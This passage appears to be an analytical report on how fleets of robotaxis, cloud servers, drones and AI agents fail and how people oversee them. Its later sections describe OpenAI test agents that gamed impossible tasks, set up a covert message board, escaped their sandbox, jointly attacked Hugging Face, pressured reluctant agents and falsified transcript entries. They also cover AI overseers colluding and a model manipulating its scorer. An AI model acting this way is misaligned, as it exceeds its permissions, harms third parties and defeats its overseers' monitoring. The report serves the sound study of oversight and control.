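The remote service was still working but overloaded. Waymo has not disclosed the real numbers, but suppose twenty staff each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, even though the staff are working as fast as before. After half an hour, a new request has 300 others ahead of it, and the car waits seven and a half minutes in an intersection. Shortening this queue would take more staff or fewer requests, not a standby server.

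Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, and in over 96% of these the car later drove on by itself. The total includes cars held up by ordinary traffic as well as those stopped at dark traffic signals. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to confuse stops with cars, since one car can stop several times. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 instances.

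Most of the stops were therefore temporary, but some did harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to move a third Waymo. These counts are probably low, because city staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

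Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. Reported incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo had already suspended rides by then, but this did not move the cars that were stuck. Mass Transit (2026) describes text messages, obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle, in which Waymo's chief executive told the mayor at 8:24 p.m. that staff had cleared the locations the mayor had listed before 7, but that nobody had passed this on.

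### What Waymo changed and what regulators found

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so it can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. This is a hybrid solution, since a central service sends one piece of information to every car and each car then makes more of its own decisions. The drawback is that people check fewer of those decisions.

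Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout was an "operational management failure", apparently not a software failure in the cars. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations. Backup staff would help only if they could start work within minutes. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time and has more than 4,000 now, so the same blackout could produce a longer queue of requests unless the changes reduce their number enough. SFMTA has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size.

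The regulators have said little about what went wrong. At a conference on 9 January, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number of stops three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it declined to disclose how long the cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it had per remote operator. An outsider would need the second figure to estimate how the next surge will go.

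In May, the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) found the answer responsive and approved Waymo's expansion to more of California. San Diego's public transport agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the commission's staff ruled the objection outside their remit because they check whether a company's passenger safety plan is complete, while the state's Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for safety on the road. The approval is therefore not a finding that the cars would cope with another blackout, and neither regulator appears to have published such a finding.

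### The halt in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at about 8:57 p.m. (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). More than 100 cars stopped, some of them on elevated ring roads with fast traffic on both sides. The doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Police reported no injuries. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

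The only official statement about the cause is the police's preliminary one, that it was a "system failure". Other explanations are weaker:

- A screen in one car blamed a malfunction of the driving system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*.
- Customer service told passengers that it was a network problem.
- Industry insiders guessed that a safety self-check had stopped the cars, as HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* reports.
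- A July article, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped as a precaution, but cites no official finding.

According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu had still not disclosed the cause in September.

A hundred cars could stop together because a central server failed, because the network between the servers and the cars went down, or because the cars all ran the same faulty software and the same event triggered the fault, such as a certain time or a bad map update. One passenger's car drove itself to the side of the road after nearly two hours, so at least that car could still move. A restored connection could explain this, but so could a restart of the car's own software.

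The right remedy depends on the cause. A second server helps against a server failure, but not against a network failure that cuts off both. Cars that can pull over without a connection would cope with either. If the fault was in the cars, it might have disabled that ability too, and the better protection would be to give new software to a few cars first or to run two versions. To identify the cause, an investigator would need the cars' and servers' logs from the minutes before the first stop.

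The Baidu outage led China to stop issuing new driverless vehicle permits to any company, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Permits resumed in July, San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. By early August, four months after the halt, people could order Baidu's cars again in three districts of Wuhan, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The authorities have also proposed road safety legislation that sets out manufacturers' responsibilities, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026).

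### The same fault in every car

Waymo's recalls are clearer examples of a common-cause fault. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 robotaxis because their software might let them drive into standing water on faster roads, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo recalls nearly 3,800 robotaxis for glitch* (2026). Each car could make the same mistake in the same conditions, so the fault could remain hidden until the weather changed. No server had failed, and the cars did not all stop at once.

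Shared software can also make repairs faster. After a second recall, over construction zones on freeways, Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June and began returning to freeways nine days later, according to the recall report filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). If its cars had run several versions of the software, Waymo would have had to test and repair each version.

In November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five US areas where it had allowed them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). When all the cars drive by the same rules, a problem seen in one state may also occur in others. Waymo's other services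 could continue, so the response was much narrower than stopping the fleet.

### Three helpers that got in each other's way

The best-documented of these outages occurred at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, and involved no robots. Many AWS services use a database called DynamoDB, and programs look up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. In October 2025, the DNS entry for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia became empty. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains why.

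One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for spreading traffic over the database's machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently in separate locations, and each can put a plan into effect. If one stops, the other two carry on. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A took plan 10, checked that it was newer than the plan in use, and started to apply it. It was unusually slow because it had to keep retrying.
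2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many more plans, and Enactor B quickly applied plan 50 everywhere.
3. Enactor A finally reached the database's main entry and replaced plan 50 with plan 10. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not check again.
4. Enactor B, having finished, deleted all plans much older than 50. That included plan 10, which was now in use, so the entry lost all its addresses.

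The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

This sequence could not have happened with only one Enactor, because no second process would have deleted the first one's plan while it was being applied. The spare copies that protected the system against a breakdown also created a new way for it to fail. If each Enactor had compared plan numbers at the moment of writing, the system would have rejected A's old plan and could have kept the spare copies. Raft's servers similarly reject every message from a leader whose term has ended.

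Two distributed processes caused the failure, and it spread because a great many services depended on a single directory entry. Since the system had central parts, including that entry and a single Planner, the failure is not a simple argument for central control.

### Fourteen hours for a three-hour fault

The entry became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but some of the main disruptions lasted almost 12 more hours, until 2:20 p.m.

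EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, has managers that check in with each physical machine every few minutes. These check-ins depend on DynamoDB, so they failed during the outage, and the machines' registrations gradually lapsed. When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to register all the machines again at once. Each registration took so long that it timed out and went back into the queue, so the managers were fully busy but made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers began limiting new work and restarting selected managers at 4:14 a.m., and every machine was registered by 5:28.

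The next problem was a backlog of network settings. New virtual servers started before their settings arrived, so automatic health checks marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of service. This was another safeguard that made a failure worse. At 9:36, engineers turned off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy equipment back.

Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could use those copies. The customer support site moved to another region as planned, but it still locked out legitimate users because its designers had prepared for the account system to stop responding, and instead it returned wrong data, which is a Byzantine fault. Some customers in other parts of the world could not use the Redshift database because its software checked their user groups with a service in Virginia.

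AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also planned to limit how much equipment the health checks can remove at once, and to test recovery at scale.

### When stopping is not safe

A drone show has even fewer fallback options. On 21 December 2024, several drones collided and fell during a holiday show in Orlando, Florida, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, the whole show was positioned seven degrees off the plan, and the operator had not sent each drone the final launch settings. The drones all depended on the same preparations, so one mistake on the ground could put many of them in the wrong place. The city cancelled the second show that evening.

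| Case | Trigger | What the machines shared | What they did | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Power cut | Remote staff and phone networks | Waited for an answer, some in intersections | Rides resumed the next day |
| Wuhan | Unknown | Not established | Stopped, many in traffic lanes | Up to two hours for passengers, four months for partial service |
| AWS | Two Enactors interfered | One directory entry | Running servers continued, new ones failed to start | Under 3 hours for the database, over 14 for the rest |
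| Orlando | Errors in preparation | Show position and launch settings | Collided and fell | Second show cancelled |

The right fallback depends on where a machine is when it loses contact. A warehouse robot that loses its server can usually stand still without hurting anyone, but a car on an elevated ring road can't safely do the same, and a drone in the air has to land somewhere. A draft Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require driverless cars to handle lost connections and failed remote help with their own systems.

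A fallback that is safe for one machine can also be harmful when many use it together. One car that stops to wait for advice delays a few drivers, but dozens stopped in the same streets can block ambulances and one another. Designers who test the fallback on a single car will not see this problem. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately. Having cars pull over before they ask for help would reduce the problem, as would having a central program decide which car to move first.

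### The days when nothing happens

These failures should be weighed against a great deal of ordinary operation. Waymo gives about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian account of a Fast Company investigation. Baidu reported that by mid-2026 its cars had driven more than 350 million kilometres autonomously, over 240 million of them without anyone at the wheel. Both fleets are hybrids, in which a central service assigns rides and each car drives itself. Control is often more central in warehouses, where Amazon had deployed a million robots by 2025, according to the company.

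Such totals show that central services can support very large fleets from day to day, but not how reliable those services are, because the companies do not publish how many hours they lose to each kind of fault. There is also no distributed fleet of similar size doing the same work for comparison.

News coverage and lists of incidents give a distorted picture of how much work fleets lose, because they include outages, such as a hundred stopped cars, but leave out small daily inefficiencies, such as slightly longer routes. Suppose one warehouse has central control and loses 12 hours a year to outages, while another has distributed control and never stops, but does 2% less work. If both are scheduled to run around the clock all year, the second loses the equivalent of 175 hours, almost fifteen times as much.

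Companies' own reports have the same bias. AWS promises a public account only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers. Smaller problems come to light mainly when somebody looks for them. Fast Company obtained hundreds of pages of records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix, and found that San Francisco's bus drivers had logged more than 100 problems with Waymo cars. The city's emergency department records dozens of incidents a month. Cummings estimates that each such delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve.

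The bias can also hide failures of distributed control. If robots without a server get stuck in pairs for a few minutes at a time, they may lose more work in a year than they would in one big outage, but no investigator will report these stoppages. Total lost hours, however, don't capture all the harm. A warehouse can make up twelve hours of lost work the following week, but there is no way to make up a 40-minute delay to an ambulance, and a failure that stops every car at once is more likely to cause such a delay.

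## Evidence on human oversight

Oversight depends on people's capacity as well as on the machines. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, Waymo's remote staff were overloaded. People need to be able to see what the machines do, understand it, stop or correct them, and work out who is responsible. A control structure can help with one of these abilities and hinder another.

| Ability | Central control | Hierarchy | Distributed control |
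|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | One log holds every order, but may lack events that units didn't report | Each level sends up a summary, which may leave out early signs of trouble | Each unit has its own log, and someone has to combine them |
| Understanding | The data and the decision are in one place, though a learned controller may be hard to explain | An investigator follows an order down through the levels | The result may come from many small decisions that each look reasonable |
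| Stopping or correcting | One command reaches every connected unit | One command stops a group if its controller passes it on | Every unit has to receive the command and obey it |
| Assigning responsibility | Usually the controller's operator | Depends on the level where the mistake arose | May involve many owners |

When two warehouse robots controlled by a server block each other in an aisle, an engineer can look up the routes the server sent them. Without a server, the engineer needs logs from both robots, recorded with synchronised clocks, to find out which robot reserved the aisle first. Stopping the robots is less of a problem, because a distributed fleet can still have one emergency button if every robot stops when it receives the signal. A designer can therefore centralise the emergency stop and still leave everyday decisions to the robots.

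### How many robots one person can manage

Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. Let NT (neglect time) be how long a robot works well without attention, and IT (interaction time) how long a person needs to help it. Then

fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

If a robot works for 95 seconds and then needs 5 seconds of help, one person can manage 95/5 + 1 = 20 robots. If the person also needs 5 seconds to work out what the robot was doing, that number falls to 95/10 + 1 = 10.5, or ten robots in practice.

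The formula assumes that robots need help at evenly spaced times. If all twenty stop at once, the last one waits 95 seconds even if the operator spends only 5 seconds on each. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit for quiet periods and a poor guide to how many robots one operator can handle in an emergency.

In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could efficiently monitor the condition of up to 15 drones, given enough automation and good displays. The researchers separately studied the further job of directing the drones' missions and cameras. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* cites a study in which people navigating four drones had the highest workload when they steered by hand. More autonomy does not remove the workload, because the person still has to make sense of everything the swarm reports. According to *Swarm Metaverse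 for Multi-Level Autonomy Using Digital Twins*, people do better as supervisors who set goals than as operators who steer, since operators get tired, switch between tasks and lose track of the overall situation.

One person can direct more robots by giving orders to groups. If each of the twenty robots in the example is replaced by a group of five that needs no more attention than a single robot, the same person can direct a hundred. That assumption is optimistic, because a group has more parts that can go wrong.

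### A hundred vehicles in the field

OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, held a series of field exercises with a mixed swarm of drones and ground vehicles at military training sites. Each exercise lasted several days and used more vehicles than the one before, with over 100 in the last. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the swarm's commanders.

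According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, commanders directed the vehicles by choosing a prepared "play", as a quarterback does in American football, rather than by driving them. They could make small adjustments to the play. Every ten minutes they reported their workload, stress and fatigue, and in the final exercise they also wore physiological sensors.

IEEE Spectrum reports that the commanders were overloaded 3% of the time in one particularly difficult urban exercise. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that their estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions. In a three-hour mission, 3% is about five minutes. A commander who reports every ten minutes could miss a peak that short, so the sensors were a useful addition.

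The exercises are good evidence that one trained person can choose tactics for a hundred vehicles. They are weaker evidence about oversight, because workload measures how busy the commander is, and a commander with time to spare may still overlook a vehicle doing the wrong thing. The exercises also didn't compare the swarm with one under a different control structure.

A swarm with one commander can still need other people to run it, and a buyer estimating staff should count them all. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles over five large field experiments. The commander followed the situation without directing the swarm. An operator turned the mission plan into tactics, a "health engineer" monitored the network and the individual vehicles, and a field operations officer and support staff looked after the equipment.

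### Commands that come too early

In the fan-out formula, robots gradually get into trouble without an operator's attention, but attention can also make a swarm perform worse. In 2012, Phillip Walker and colleagues used the term "neglect benevolence" for cases where an operator gets a better result by leaving a swarm alone for a while before giving the next command.

Suppose two groups of ten robots start 80 metres apart and drive towards each other to merge, each at 1 metre per second. Robots can relay messages up to 50 metres, so the groups come within range of each other after 15 seconds. If the operator orders "go north" after 5 seconds, and the operator's radio reaches only the first group, that group leaves and the second arrives at an empty meeting point. If the operator gives the order 10 seconds later, the first group can relay it to the second, and it reaches all twenty robots.

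An operator can also make a swarm overshoot by correcting it too early. For example, an operator orders a turn of 40 degrees, and the order spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Ten seconds later the swarm has turned only 20 degrees on average, so the operator orders 20 more. The correction is reasonable given what the operator can see, but the first order is still spreading, and once both orders have taken full effect the swarm has turned 60 degrees.

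Waiting is wrong if the robots are about to hit something. The operator therefore needs a display that shows where the swarm is now and predicts where it will settle. A central controller that sends each robot its own order avoids the first problem, but it can still overshoot if its information arrives late.

### Agents that built their own organisation

People in the field exercises at least knew how the swarm was organised, but the people in charge of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026 did not know how their agents were organised. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to break into a piece of test software in a specified way. It intended the agents to be independent and unable to contact each other or the internet.

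Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for each other on a shared service meant for installing software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

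The agents developed a loose form of hybrid control within days:

- **Coordinators.** The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger remaining budget. While active, the newcomer sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. The agents it chose often passed parts of their work on, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that led back to it. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.
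- **Rules for shared resources.** An agent could own a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When one owner stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a riskier plan.
- **Proof of identity.** After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. One agent appears to have acted on a signature without checking it.
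- **Recruiters.** Some agents persuaded others with little budget left to run experiments that could make their own tasks fail but might help the group.

No person had appointed the coordinators or written these rules. The rules didn't always work. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's files and complained about it, much like the programming teams at Cursor.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish. All eleven agents identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by then, and activity fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators may not explain the fall, because many ordinary members stopped too and the attack had not produced the information the agents wanted.

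The group also influenced what its members were willing to do. Over 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack, although they recognised that it went beyond their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on. A few agents refused to take part, and some objected on the board, but this did not stop the others.

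### What OpenAI could see and stop

OpenAI took more than two months to respond to the whole problem, even though it owned the test machines and the logs. Based on the first table, this should have put it in a good position to see what was happening.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known note for other agents, during training |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
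| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic causes an outage, and the security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, which erases the board, and agents start a new one |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face locks them out |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

The leaders of the July response did not know about the board or understand how much it mattered. The failure was therefore in passing information between groups of people, and a better log alone would not have fixed that. Erasing the board removed the agents' messages, but the agents still had impossible tasks and another way to communicate.

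OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors available in July may have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved some of its monitoring with hindsight.

Understanding the attack was harder than detecting it. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent six days at OpenAI. They had to match messages on the board with the agents that wrote and read them, because the board did not contain the agents' reasoning and no single transcript showed the whole plan. Most transcripts had small gaps, and at least 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

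No person could read all this in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, with roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was examining. Since the same model had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, although they found no case of it lying. An overseer of a very large group may have to rely on a model in this way, and someone then has to check that model.

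collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, yet they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The outside researchers who found the posts couldn't see the agents' reasoning, so they could only make an informed guess about motives.

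OpenAI has since made such monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A group of agents can do a lot in that time. In the first three hours of the July board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about 200 every half hour. OpenAI eventually wants to automate shutdown in severe cases. It has also set clearer rules on who may stop or restart a run, and according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it is centralising its response to incidents.

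### One overseer or several

A central overseer needs to watch only one place and use only one switch, but it can spread its own errors to every machine, as can an orchestrator that checks its agents' work. Anyone who controls the centre also controls everything connected to it.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, discuss this problem for future markets in which agents with different owners buy and sell services. They think very general abilities could first appear in such a network, with no single agent having them all. Enforcing rules there would take some central infrastructure, such as a register of agents. But people, or the agents themselves, could take control of it and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene.

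Separate overseers help most when they make different mistakes. Kohli's nine language models were equivalent to only about two independent voters, which suggests that a panel of AI overseers would protect less well than its size implies.

AI overseers might also cooperate with the agents they are supposed to check. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that many safety methods use one AI system to watch another, and that these methods fail if the two collude. In a related experiment, they trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate other models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another language model, and never when told that it was a person. The experiment shows that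 such behaviour can arise without an instruction to cheat, but it provides little evidence of how common the behaviour would be, because the training had supplied the method.

Even honest overseers can miss a problem if each watches only one agent. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which single models produced deliberately vulnerable computer code in under 3% of attempts. Combining a capable model that had strict safeguards with a weaker one that had few raised this to 43%. The capable model can do the difficult but harmless-looking parts and leave the rest to the weaker one, so someone who reads only the capable model's log may see nothing wrong.

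Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents could be easier to govern than one very capable system, because regulators can watch transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a model. This is plausible when the agents can communicate only through monitored channels. OpenAI's agents found other channels, so the argument depends heavily on how reliably agents can be confined to the monitored ones.

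### Who is responsible

Hammond and colleagues distinguish two legal difficulties. Even with one agent, it may be unclear who is liable if neither its developer nor its user intended the harm or should reasonably have expected it. When several agents contribute to the harm, a court also has to divide responsibility among the people behind them. The existing rule of joint and several liability could help with the second difficulty, since it lets an injured person claim the full amount from any liable party, but it doesn't help if the court finds nobody liable.

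Tomašev and colleagues compare a group of agents to a company, which the law can hold responsible without first identifying the employee at fault. The comparison works well for a fleet with one owner. In the Hugging Face case, one company had started all the agents and set their tasks, regardless of how the agents later divided the work. But if ten companies' delivery robots each stop for a good reason and together block an ambulance, there is no single company to hold responsible, and each owner can show that its robot behaved sensibly.

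### Identity, records and shutdown

Most proposals for governing groups of agents aim to help people answer these questions afterwards, or stop the group in time. Tomašev and colleagues say many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice. Most of the existing evidence is about parts of the proposals or related systems.

| Proposal | Closest evidence | What remains to be tested |
|---|---|---|
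| An identity for every agent, linked to a legal owner | OpenAI's agents signed messages to each other | The link to an owner, including for agents that other agents create |
| Records that nobody can secretly change | Strobel and colleagues' robots shared a blockchain | Complete records for large groups with many owners |
| Automatic limits and pauses | Stock exchanges pause trading after sharp price movements | Suitable triggers for groups of AI agents |
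| Shutdown that includes delegated work | Operators can stop runs on their own machines | Finding and stopping work that agents have passed to other owners' agents |

An agent's identity would start with a digital signature that other agents cannot forge, and a central directory would link that signature to a person or company. The signatures on the message board were not linked in this way, so readers could tell that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any authority to give orders.

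Tomašev and colleagues propose a log in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that later changes to an entry can be detected. The log cannot show whether an entry was true when the agent wrote it, and it does not include messages that agents send elsewhere. Complete logs also expose the private business of the agents' owners, so Hammond and colleagues call for monitoring methods that protect privacy.

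Automatic limits could work in stages. A sudden rise in messages might first make each message more expensive or slow down the busiest agents, and only a serious alarm would pause the whole system. Agents that knew the threshold could stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues propose varying the thresholds and keeping them secret. They also propose letting the system restart safely after a false alarm.

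Shutting down an agent also has to include stopping the work it delegated. If agent A gives tasks to B and C, and C passes part of its task to D, stopping A leaves B, C and D running. Stopping the busiest coordinator in July would likewise not have stopped the agents that already had its assignments. An operator therefore needs a current record of which agent gave which task to which other agent. Hammond and colleagues also mention tools for undoing agents' actions. These could restore a deleted file or cancel an order, but nobody can undo the disclosure of private data.

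OpenAI has tested some safeguards on individual agents. In an evaluation it built after the incident, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used with it in ChatGPT. The result is encouraging, but the evaluation did not test whether a group of agents with those safeguards could still persuade one another to do something that each would refuse alone.

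Such safeguards also make agents slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues warn that careful agents could lose business to careless ones, and suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. Insurers could charge owners according to risk. Both ideas require measuring the risk posed by a group of agents, which is difficult while most tests cover one agent at a time.

The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. Wijk and colleagues' investigation was an early trial of this. OpenAI gave them far more data than outsiders usually get, and invited them back twice when the first data sets proved incomplete. But OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's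 safeguards, its own investigation and the later break-in to its systems, so for these the public still depends mainly on the company's account.
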